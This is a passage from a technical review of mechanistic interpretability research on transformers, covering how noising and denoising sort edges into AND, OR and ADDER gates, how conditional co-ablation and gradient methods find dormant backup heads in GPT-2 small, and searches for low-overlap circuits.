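To tell the gates apart, Chen and colleagues search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges.

The AND, OR and ADDER labels were checked in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) by removing one or two edges of the same type from the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

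These results support the labels on average, but the sorting rule can mislabel one input of an OR or AND gate. ACDC and EdgePruning recover one input of an OR gate with noising. Denoising also recovers that input, so it appears in both circuits and is labeled ADDER. The same happens to the one input of an AND gate that these methods recover with denoising. Only EAP fits the rule as stated, because it misses OR gates completely with noising and AND gates completely with denoising.

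The sizes of the two circuits also affect the labels. Each search needs a cut-off for how large an edge's effect must be to include it in the circuit. If the noising cut-off is looser, the noising circuit contains extra ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the rule labels them AND. If the denoising cut-off is looser, the rule labels the extra ADDER edges OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Their measure of mislabelling was high for AND gates when the denoising circuit was much smaller and for OR gates when it was much larger. It was acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they kept the sizes similar in all their experiments.

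If the noising and denoising circuits have exactly the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising, so the rule would give equal counts of AND and OR edges in any network. Chen and colleagues matched the sizes only roughly and counted gates within a combined circuit, so their AND and OR counts can differ, but the gate proportions are still weak evidence about the model itself.

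The reported proportions vary with the search method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP gave far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning gave mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the methods select edges. ACDC keeps every edge above its threshold, whereas the other two tend to select edges with large individual effects, and an edge in an AND or OR gate gets only a share of the gate's effect.

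### Combined circuits in GPT-2 small

The combined method selects edges by adding the errors from noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues tested it on three tasks in GPT-2 small: IOI; a greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year; and an agreement task, in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves". They compared circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

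In the complement test, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest with EAP. Combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful when run alone, except with EAP, where the noising circuits did much worse. Denoising circuits were the least faithful, which matches the gate analysis, because denoising can leave out inputs that an AND gate needs.

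The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how much that count fell on IOI when they used the combined method instead of noising alone.

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
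| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction to OR gates, because noising selects arbitrarily at each one. The reductions grow with circuit size, but so does the number of edges on which two circuits could disagree. For EdgePruning, the reduction is 4% to 5% of that number at every size. Averaging may explain some of this reduction, because the combined EdgePruning mask is the mean of two separately trained masks, and the mean of two noisy estimates usually varies less than either alone.

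The gates that ACDC found on IOI fit the known circuit. OR gates almost always connect senders with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads that feed a backup name mover. AND gates usually combine senders with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. ADDER gates contribute most to the output. The OR gates suggest that the simultaneous redundancy Mueller found missing from the literature does occur in GPT-2 small, mostly between similar heads a few layers apart.

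The three name movers form an ADDER gate at the output, yet the model compensates when they are removed. These findings are compatible because they concern different interventions. Cutting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves its edges to later heads intact, so the backups still receive its signal and nothing triggers them to compensate. An edge can therefore look additive even when the component it comes from has a backup.

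Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical because combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones. They also assume in their analysis that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output.

### Comparing joint and separate ablations

Gong and colleagues compared joint with separate ablations for the name movers and their backups. For two components, the same comparison can be written as a ratio:

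$$\frac{\text{damage from removing both}}{\text{damage from removing each alone, summed}}$$

The ratio of the joint ablation effect to the sum of the separate effects is 1 for an ADDER gate. For the toy backup with $r = 0.7$, it is $2/(0.6+0)$, or about 3.3. An OR gate has no finite ratio because each separate effect is zero. For GPT-2 small's eleven name movers and backups, the ratio was 1.9. A ratio above 1 indicates that single ablations miss some of the components' importance.

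Ratios below 1 are harder to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports such ratios for Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes of a single cell as its tokens. The components were features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network had identified. Most of the features tested together belonged to the same biological pathway, such as cell division.

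The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. If the features in a group have equal effects, removing two does 1.48 times the damage of removing one, and removing three does 1.77 times the damage, so each further removal adds less. Kendiukhov tested only eight triples, but the pattern was consistent across them. About 94% of the measured effects on later features were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only 0.14% were larger.

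Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, meaning that the features' contributions overlap. This differs from a dormant backup because each single ablation already does visible damage. Adding up the single effects would overstate the group's importance, whereas with a dormant backup the sum would understate it.

The ratios do not support the study's further conclusion that the model has no gates that require several of these features at once. In a two-input AND gate, removing either input causes the full damage and removing both causes no more, so the ratio is 0.5. The rarity of larger-than-additive effects is evidence against OR gates and dormant backups among the tested features, but some of the overlap could still come from AND gates or from features that feed one another.

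### How many smallest circuits there can be

For a circuit to be faithful, it needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues prove this for single gates, and it has a direct consequence for uniqueness. If a network has $m$ independent OR gates and gate $i$ has $k_i$ interchangeable inputs, the number of smallest faithful circuits is

$$k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m$$

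Ten two-input gates give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ circuits, all equally small and equally faithful.

These circuits may differ only slightly. Suppose they all require the same 90 edges, and each also includes one edge from each of the ten OR gates. Two circuits that use different edges at every gate still share 90 of the 110 edges found in either, an overlap of 0.82. Two circuits picked at random use the same edge at five gates on average, which gives an overlap of about 0.90. Overlap is low only when the alternatives make up most of the circuit, as they do when each OR input has its own long path behind it.

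The count also assumes independent choices. If a second OR gate feeds only one input of the first, the choice at the second gate matters only when the circuit uses that input, so two gates give three circuits instead of four. Partial backups make the count depend on the required faithfulness. In the toy model with $r = 0.7$, the backup alone reaches 70% of the intact margin, so there are two smallest circuits if the requirement is 70% but only one if it is 90%.

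The complement test reverses the rule, because removing a circuit disables every gate only if the circuit contains all the inputs of each OR gate and at least one input of each AND gate. A circuit that is faithful and passes the complement test must therefore include every input of every gate, so only one circuit passes both tests. But this holds only for gates that connect directly to the output. In the earlier example with two pathways, where $a_1$ feeds $b_1$ and $a_2$ feeds $b_2$, the circuits $\{a_1, b_1, a_2\}$ and $\{a_1, b_1, b_2\}$ both pass both tests.

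Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit too large. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a small logical network that computes $x_2$ from two binary inputs. Its output is the exclusive or ($\oplus$) of its components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$$

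(A sixth component is always 0.) The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output, and removing any one of its components breaks it. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which gives the right output by itself. A search that tests only single removals would stop at three components and miss this smaller circuit.

The same network has five circuits that each fail if any component is removed: $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Requiring the smallest circuit would select only $\{v_1\}$ and exclude the pairs, which are also valid, share no component with $\{v_1\}$ and compute the answer differently.

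Listing all such circuits in a real network is probably infeasible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that counting the minimal circuits of a multilayer perceptron, even for a single input, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. The proof concerns the worst case, and a trained network could have structure that makes counting easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

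### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

A set of components is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. A set is breaking if ablating it from the full model destroys the behaviour. The two kinds of set are closely related if adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity.

Under monotonicity, every sufficient set $S$ shares at least one component with every breaking set $B$. If they shared none, $S$ would lie inside $M \setminus B$, the model without $B$. Adding the rest of $M \setminus B$ to $S$ would keep it sufficient, so $M \setminus B$ would itself be sufficient. But $M \setminus B$ is insufficient, because $B$ is a breaking set.

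Conversely, a set that shares a component with every breaking set must be sufficient. If it weren't, the components outside it would form a breaking set that shares no component with it.

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest sufficient circuit is a smallest hitting set for all the breaking sets, and that a smallest breaking set is a smallest hitting set for all the sufficient circuits. The two-pathway example has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_2\}$. Its minimal breaking sets contain one component from each pathway: $\{a_1, a_2\}$, $\{a_1, b_2\}$, $\{b_1, a_2\}$ and $\{b_1, b_2\}$.

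By this relation, a component forms a breaking set by itself only if it belongs to every sufficient circuit. Removing components one at a time therefore finds only the components that all sufficient circuits share. The two-pathway example has no such components, so every single ablation leaves the behaviour intact.

Engineers have long used the same relation to study system failures. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind security protocols, describes its use in fault-tree analysis. A minimal cut set is a group of faults that together cause a failure, and a minimal path set is a group of working parts that together prevent it.

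Hadad and colleagues also use the relation to search for provably smallest circuits. Their algorithm tests small groups of components to find breaking sets, then computes a smallest hitting set for those it finds. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, so if the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. The hitting set was faithful in some runs, and in some runs a simpler greedy search found a circuit of the minimum size.

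They tested small vision models with 8 to 72 components and looked for breaking sets of up to three components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Finding the eleven name movers and backups by testing every group of eleven heads would take about $10^{16}$ tests. Adolfi and colleagues show that testing whether a behaviour survives every possible ablation becomes feasible when there are few candidate components, so a method that first narrows down the candidates could help a lot.

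### Disjoint rivals and the complement test

Monotonicity also limits what kind of alternative a circuit can have. Suppose that circuit $C$ has a rival $D$ that is sufficient and shares no component with it. Removing $C$ leaves all of $D$ in place, together with any components that belong to neither. If adding components never hurts, then

$$F(M \setminus C) \geq F(D)$$

where $F$ is the score on the task. Since $D$ can do the task alone, the model can still do it without $C$, and $C$ fails the complement test.

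If a circuit passes the test in a monotonic network, every sufficient circuit must therefore share at least one component with it, but not necessarily more than one. Two circuits of 100 edges could both pass with only one edge in common, an overlap of about 0.005. So a good complement score can rule out another sufficient circuit that is fully separate, but not one with very low overlap.

### When adding a component hurts

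Real transformers violate the monotonicity assumption because some components push the output away from the correct answer. For example, after all three name movers are removed from the isolated IOI circuit, adding name mover 9.6 back lowers the score.

An invented example shows how this can make the argument about rivals fail. Suppose that $C$ adds 2 to the margin, $D$ adds 2 and a suppressing component $N$ subtracts 2. The full model has a margin of 2, and so does $C$ or $D$ alone. Removing $C$ leaves $D$ and $N$, which cancel to give 0, and removing $D$ leaves $C$ and $N$, which also cancel. $C$ and $D$ are therefore both faithful circuits that pass the complement test, although they share no components. Similarly, in the logical network of Hadad and colleagues, $\{v_1\}$ passes the test even though $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is a separate rival.

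Copy-suppressing heads weaken this effect, because they suppress less when there is less to suppress. If $N$ always subtracts half of what $C$ and $D$ write, the intact margin is still $4 - 2 = 2$. Removing $C$ leaves $2 - 1 = 1$, so the remainder keeps half the margin. How well the complement test detects a disjoint rival therefore depends on how the suppressing components respond to the removal.

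Hadad and colleagues give one condition that guarantees monotonicity. A circuit must stay faithful whatever values the components outside it take, within a range that includes their normal values. Adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at a value the condition already covered, so the larger circuit is still faithful. The guarantee also assumes that the network could reach any mixture of activations from different inputs, which may not be true of a trained model.

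Ordinary ablation tests check far less than this, usually a single replacement value for each component. Hadad and colleagues took circuits that were faithful under zero or mean ablation in their vision models and varied the replacement values over a continuous range. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed faithful, depending on the model and the ablation.

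## Methods for finding dormant backup components

The most direct way to find a dormant backup is to ablate every combination of components and look for those that do unexpected damage. A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ combinations, and each needs its own run. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that means about $2 \times 10^{43}$ runs per prompt. Practical methods reduce this number by assuming something about the backup, such as which components it stands in for or when it is active.

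### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, assumes that the researcher already knows the primary components. It measures the ablation effect of every other component twice, once with the primary components in place and once without them:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $d_u$.
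3. Ablate the whole primary set $S$ together. The resulting logits are the new baseline.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and record the change from the new baseline, $d_{u|S}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(d_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(d_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If the intact model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the ablation changes that token's logit by $d_i$, then, averaged over prompts,

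$$\mathcal{E}(d) = \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar{d})^2, \qquad \bar{d} = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Gong and colleagues take the weighting from Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. Changes to likely tokens count most, and a change that shifts every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

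As an invented example, suppose the intact model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. Ablating a head alone lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.2 and leaves "John" unchanged, so $\mathcal{E} = 0.01$. After the primary heads are ablated, ablating the same head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.8, so $\mathcal{E} = 0.16$. The head's score is the difference, 0.15.

Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the method can use unlabelled prompts. But the score measures only the size of an effect, not its direction, so a head that pushes harder against the right answer after the ablation can also rank high.

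With 141 candidates, the method needs 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups leave no trace in the usual measurements of an intact model. Their construction has a backup with activation $b$ and an irrelevant component with activation $c$. Both activations are 1 normally and 0 under ablation. The logits are

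$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is the support for the answer, and $q$ is 1 while the primary components work and 0 once they are ablated. The irrelevant component doesn't appear in the formula.

When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 for any $b$, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$, which is $(1-q)\,w$, is zero. The irrelevant component also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient, and its activation equals the backup's. Any score computed only from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect is therefore the same for both. When $q = 0$, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes all of $w$.

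The proof applies to perfectly dormant backups and to scores that evaluate one component at a time. The IOI backups already contribute in the intact model, so they are not perfectly dormant. The proof also doesn't rule out scores that compare components with each other or use their weights.

### Interactions with the removed heads

The growth in a candidate's effect has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions. Take a primary set of two heads, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and write $D$ for the change in the logits from ablating a set. A pair interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

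$$I(u, s_1) = D(u, s_1) - D(u) - D(s_1)$$

The triple interaction $I(u, s_1, s_2)$ is what remains of $D(u, s_1, s_2)$ after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pair interactions. When we subtract $D(s_1, s_2)$ from $D(u, s_1, s_2)$, every term without $u$ cancels, which leaves

$$\underbrace{D(u, s_1, s_2) - D(s_1, s_2)}_{\text{effect of } u \text{ without } S} - \underbrace{D(u)}_{\text{effect of } u \text{ with } S} = I(u, s_1) + I(u, s_2) + I(u, s_1, s_2)$$

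Suppose either primary head is enough for the task and the backup takes over only when both are gone. Ablating any one or two of the three heads does no damage, but ablating all three reduces performance by 2 logits. Every pair interaction is 0 and the triple interaction is 2, so a search that tests only pairs would miss the backup. Conditional co-ablation finds it by comparing the effect of ablating the backup when both primary heads are intact, which is 0, with the effect when both are already ablated, which is 2.

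With $k$ primary heads there are $2^k - 1$ such terms, and the method gives only their sum. It doesn't show which primary head the backup stands in for, and terms of opposite sign can cancel. On the IOI circuit, a version that used only pair interactions recovered the backups almost as well as one that included higher-order interactions.

### Recovering the known IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could find the eight known backup name movers in GPT-2 small, given the three name movers as the primary set. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

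Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the version limited to pairs reached 0.927. Single ablation reached 0.603. GradDrop, a gradient method, was the best attribution method for the intact model and reached 0.665.

Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are known backups, so the top of the list can contain many other heads even when the ROC-AUC is high. Ranking heads by the difference between the two effects put four of the known backups in the top eight and six in the top twenty. Ranking by the ratio worked better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty. But the ratio becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero, as it would be for a fully dormant backup.

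Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the name movers, so testing on these backups could favour a method that also ablates the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the five weak name-copying heads that they had selected using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on these heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

The ranking depends strongly on which heads the researcher removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and size of the change in the output. When they used these sets as $S$ instead of the name movers, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

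Leaving heads out of the primary set did much less harm than including unrelated ones. A single name mover gave a result of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the result to 0.74. Researchers should therefore probably leave out any head they are unsure about.

Two other scores also did well without ablating anything. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts reached 0.93, but it requires knowing which heads are primary. Ranking them by their attention to the right name reached 0.96, but it requires knowing what a name mover attends to. The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 therefore overstates how much the ablation itself contributes on this circuit. Conditional co-ablation would have a clearer advantage where a backup works differently from the primary component or is active on different inputs.

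### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

Freezing tests whether a head's response to an ablation contributes to self-repair. The researcher ablates the primary set and holds the selected heads, $X$, at their outputs from the intact model. If $m$ is the logit difference, the repair that depends on their response is

$$m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } X)$$

Unlike ablating $X$, freezing preserves what those heads contributed before the damage and blocks only the change.

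Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random results varied widely. The responses of some of the selected heads evidently matter for the repair.

But a larger loss doesn't mean a better list of backups. The top eight heads from GradDrop included none of the known backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36. Freezing the eight heads whose output sizes tracked the name movers most closely caused a loss of 1.97. Freezing stops backups from taking over, but it also stops copy-suppressing heads from easing their suppression, which could explain some of the larger losses.

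Another test is to add the selected heads to a circuit that lacks its backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, then measured how much the logit difference fell in each. They used the gap between the two drops as a measure of the circuit's incompleteness. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight selected heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had documented had a gap of 0.30.

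A simpler score did better on this test. It ranks heads by their ablation effect after the primary heads are removed, without subtracting their ablation effect in the intact model. Its top eight heads reduced incompleteness to 0.18, but only one was a known backup, and freezing all eight caused a loss of only 0.03 logits. Incompleteness compares a single number, so heads with large effects of any kind can bring a circuit closer to the model. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the heads that do the repair.

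Gong and colleagues also compared knocking out the name movers and the eight selected heads with knocking out the name movers and the eight known backups. The logit differences after the two knockouts were 0.99 apart on average. They call this a close match, but random heads were only slightly further away, at 1.24, and removing the known backups after the name movers lowers the logit difference by only about 1.0. The match was better for the full output distribution, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

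### Other circuits and models

The results are weaker for heads other than name movers. Gong and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of primary head, using three prompt forms for each, then froze each candidate separately to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The score's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation averaged about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads.

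In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the selected heads always outperformed random ones, but not always stronger baselines. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and each method chose ten more heads to add. Adding the next ten induction heads worked better in three of the eight models, and GradDrop on the intact model did slightly better on average (6.86 times the random gain, compared with 6.70).

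One likely reason is that spare induction heads already contribute in the intact model, so ordinary scores can detect them. The method's advantage should be largest for backups that are nearly dormant. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is still the only case with a documented list of backups to check against.

### What gradient methods can recover

Even ablating components one at a time can take too much compute in a large model. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the output score. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

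The gradient estimate can fail when later components compensate. Suppose patching a head changes the score by 2 directly and by −1.9 through other components, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate becomes 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, which is 20 times too small, and the head is ranked far too low.

GradDrop, one of the two corrections that Kramár and colleagues propose, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient through that layer's output, as if the layer could not respond to the patch. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If all the compensation in the example passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 rather than 12 because blocking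 the head's own layer always gives 0. The head's score is then about 0.19, which is high enough for it to be noticed again.

Kramár and colleagues examined the three overlooked components that GradDrop corrected most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as strong cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

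This makes GradDrop good at finding a primary component whose loss the model repairs, but less good at finding the component that repairs it. In the proof's example, the backup's gradient is zero along every path, so blocking one path can't change it. Gong and colleagues tested whether gradient methods could find backups if the methods also used both states of the model. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the known IOI backups.

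| Measure of a head's effect | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters much more than how an effect is measured. For GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs, while GradDrop in both states takes 24 backward passes and attribution patching takes two. The difference would grow with the number of components. But the gradient versions need a known right answer, and in simulations a gradient score became less accurate when a backup's output mostly affected tokens other than the answer.

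The other correction by Kramár and colleagues deals with the attention softmax. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in an attention score hardly affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. They recompute the weights exactly for each patched query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model.

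Interaction-aware backpropagation, from Edin and colleagues, accounts for attention shifting between equally useful positions. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is zero. If the backward pass uses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, the gradient becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, so the score and the components that produce it receive nonzero attribution. The method also holds normalization fixed during the backward pass, so compensation through rescaling doesn't affect the gradient. However, it still uses activations from the intact model, so it may miss a head that other heads keep dormant.

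### Clues that don't require a known primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires a known set of primary components, which single ablations may also have missed. Some measurements can suggest where redundancy lies before the researcher knows which components are primary.

One clue is a disagreement between noising and denoising, which Chen and colleagues used to sort edges into gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the two effects is exactly an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

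$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

For the two-input gates described earlier, the interaction is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. A negative value therefore suggests that something else can perform the component's function. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues report that the backup name movers have negative interactions that reduce their noising effects.

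Ranking by denoising alone doesn't solve the problem, because it gives almost no credit to heads that need others to be active at the same time, such as duplicate token and previous token heads. The interaction also doesn't show which component is the substitute. It is zero whenever a component's output is the same on both prompts, so it misses a backup that produces nothing on either one.

The choice of prompts also affects the size of the interaction. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked heads similarly when the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92), but much less similarly when it used unrelated names (0.51). In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. A researcher who uses closely matched prompts may see little interaction and wrongly conclude that the circuit has no redundancy.

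A mismatch between a component's gradient and the effect of ablating it can also suggest a dormant backup. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to sort or reverse lists of numbers, then tested them on lists longer than those used in training. Ye ranked each model's 20 heads and MLP layers by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, and again by the accuracy lost when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed well on reversal (a correlation of 0.72) but poorly on sorting (0.27).

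On a sorting task, Ye called components "gradient bloats" if they ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Ablating a single bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. In two of the ten models, accuracy fell to zero.

Ye reports that the joint loss was 14 times what individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for one head. It is fairer to divide by the sum of the individual losses. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 such heads per model, so the sum would be roughly 11 points and the ratio about 4, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

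Ye concludes that gradients overvalue components that have little effect when ablated alone. The gradients were still useful for finding redundancy, because they pointed to components that looked unimportant under single ablation. Looking for components with large gradients but small ablation effects could be a low-compute way to choose which ones to test jointly. Ye's evidence comes only from toy models, and this method would miss a fully dormant backup, which would have no gradient.

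Components that are active on the same inputs may also belong to the same circuit. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position on each of 2,000 inputs. Xu marked whether each head was more or less focused on that input than its own median, and grouped heads whose marks were related. Xu then ablated a group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size.

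In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which have about a billion parameters each, ablating each of the four groups tested did more damage than ablating random groups, although one result was weak. The effect was clearest for a group of ten early heads in OLMo 1B. Ablating them cut accuracy on natural text from 28% to 10%. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, ablating a group of 22 heads improved the model's predictions, even though the statistical link between the heads was much stronger than chance. Activity patterns can therefore help identify candidate groups, but ablation is needed to show that the model relies on them.

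Xu also interprets one result as a sign of redundancy. Ablating nine heads in Pythia lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05, which Xu attributes to later layers reconstructing the heads' contribution. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the correct logit, so on average the first term fell by 2.95. The competing logits must therefore have fallen nearly as much as the correct one. A shared fall does not affect the probabilities and could happen without any reconstruction, so it is a simpler explanation for the small rise in loss.

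Xu did not compare the damage from ablating components together with the damage from ablating them separately, so the groups that passed aren't necessarily redundant. Their components could all contribute at once. The method also isn't fully automatic, because Xu chose which group to test based on existing labels for what the heads attend to.

### Assumptions, costs and blind spots

The methods differ mainly in how much the researcher must know beforehand.

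| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | A primary set | Two ablation runs per candidate | Backups for components outside the primary set |
| Growth in attribution patching or GradDrop | A primary set and a right answer | Two backward passes, or two per layer | Backups that act mainly on other tokens |
| GradDrop on the intact model | A right answer | One backward pass per layer | Backups with no gradient |
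| Interaction-aware backpropagation | A right answer | A modified backward pass | Heads that other heads keep dormant |
| Noising minus denoising | Clean and corrupted prompts | Two patched runs per component | Components with the same output on both prompts |
| Gradient compared with ablation | A measure of loss or accuracy | Gradients and one ablation run per component | Backups with no gradient |
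| Shared activity, then ablation | Varied inputs | One ablation run per group, plus controls | Backups active on different inputs |

A sensible search could combine these methods, using GradDrop or the interaction measure to suggest the primary components, conditional co-ablation to rank possible backups, and freezing and joint ablation to test the top candidates. Errors in the first step would carry over, since including a few unrelated heads in the primary set noticeably weakened the ranking. Gong and colleagues leave choosing the primary set automatically as a separate problem.

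Testing a search for backup components would require more circuits with known backups. Compiled models are one possible source. A program writes their weights directly from a known algorithm, so the true circuit is certain. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 compiled models from an existing benchmark and found practically no interaction in 99 of them, so a method could score well on those models without being able to find a backup.

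## Evidence for several low-overlap circuits behind one behaviour

Backup heads replace single steps of a computation, so they do not show whether a model has several whole circuits for one behaviour, each running from input to output and sharing little with the others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, makes the strongest claim that such circuits exist, based on a search for them in GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Makou and colleagues, found circuits with different edges that appear to carry out the same computation. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether such circuits have a common core.

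### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The search extends DiscoGP, a method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning* (2025). DiscoGP trains one number, $l_e$, for every edge $e$ in the model. The sigmoid of this number, $\sigma(l_e)$, is roughly the probability of keeping the edge. During training, the method randomly switches edges on and off according to these probabilities, then adjusts the numbers to reduce a loss. An edge that is off carries zero, and the model's weights stay fixed.

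The loss has three parts. A fidelity term rewards a circuit that gives the right answer by itself, a completeness term rewards one whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task, and a sparsity term charges for every edge kept. Chen and colleagues add a fourth term, which charges again for edges that belong to an earlier circuit $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

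Here $|E|$ is the total number of edges. If the sparsity and overlap terms have weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_o$, keeping a new edge adds about $\lambda_s/|E|$ to the penalty and reusing an old one adds $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$. The overlap term discourages reuse without forbidding it, so an edge can return if it improves the circuit enough.

On IOI prompts that GPT-2 small always answers correctly, the search produced these two circuits:

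| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
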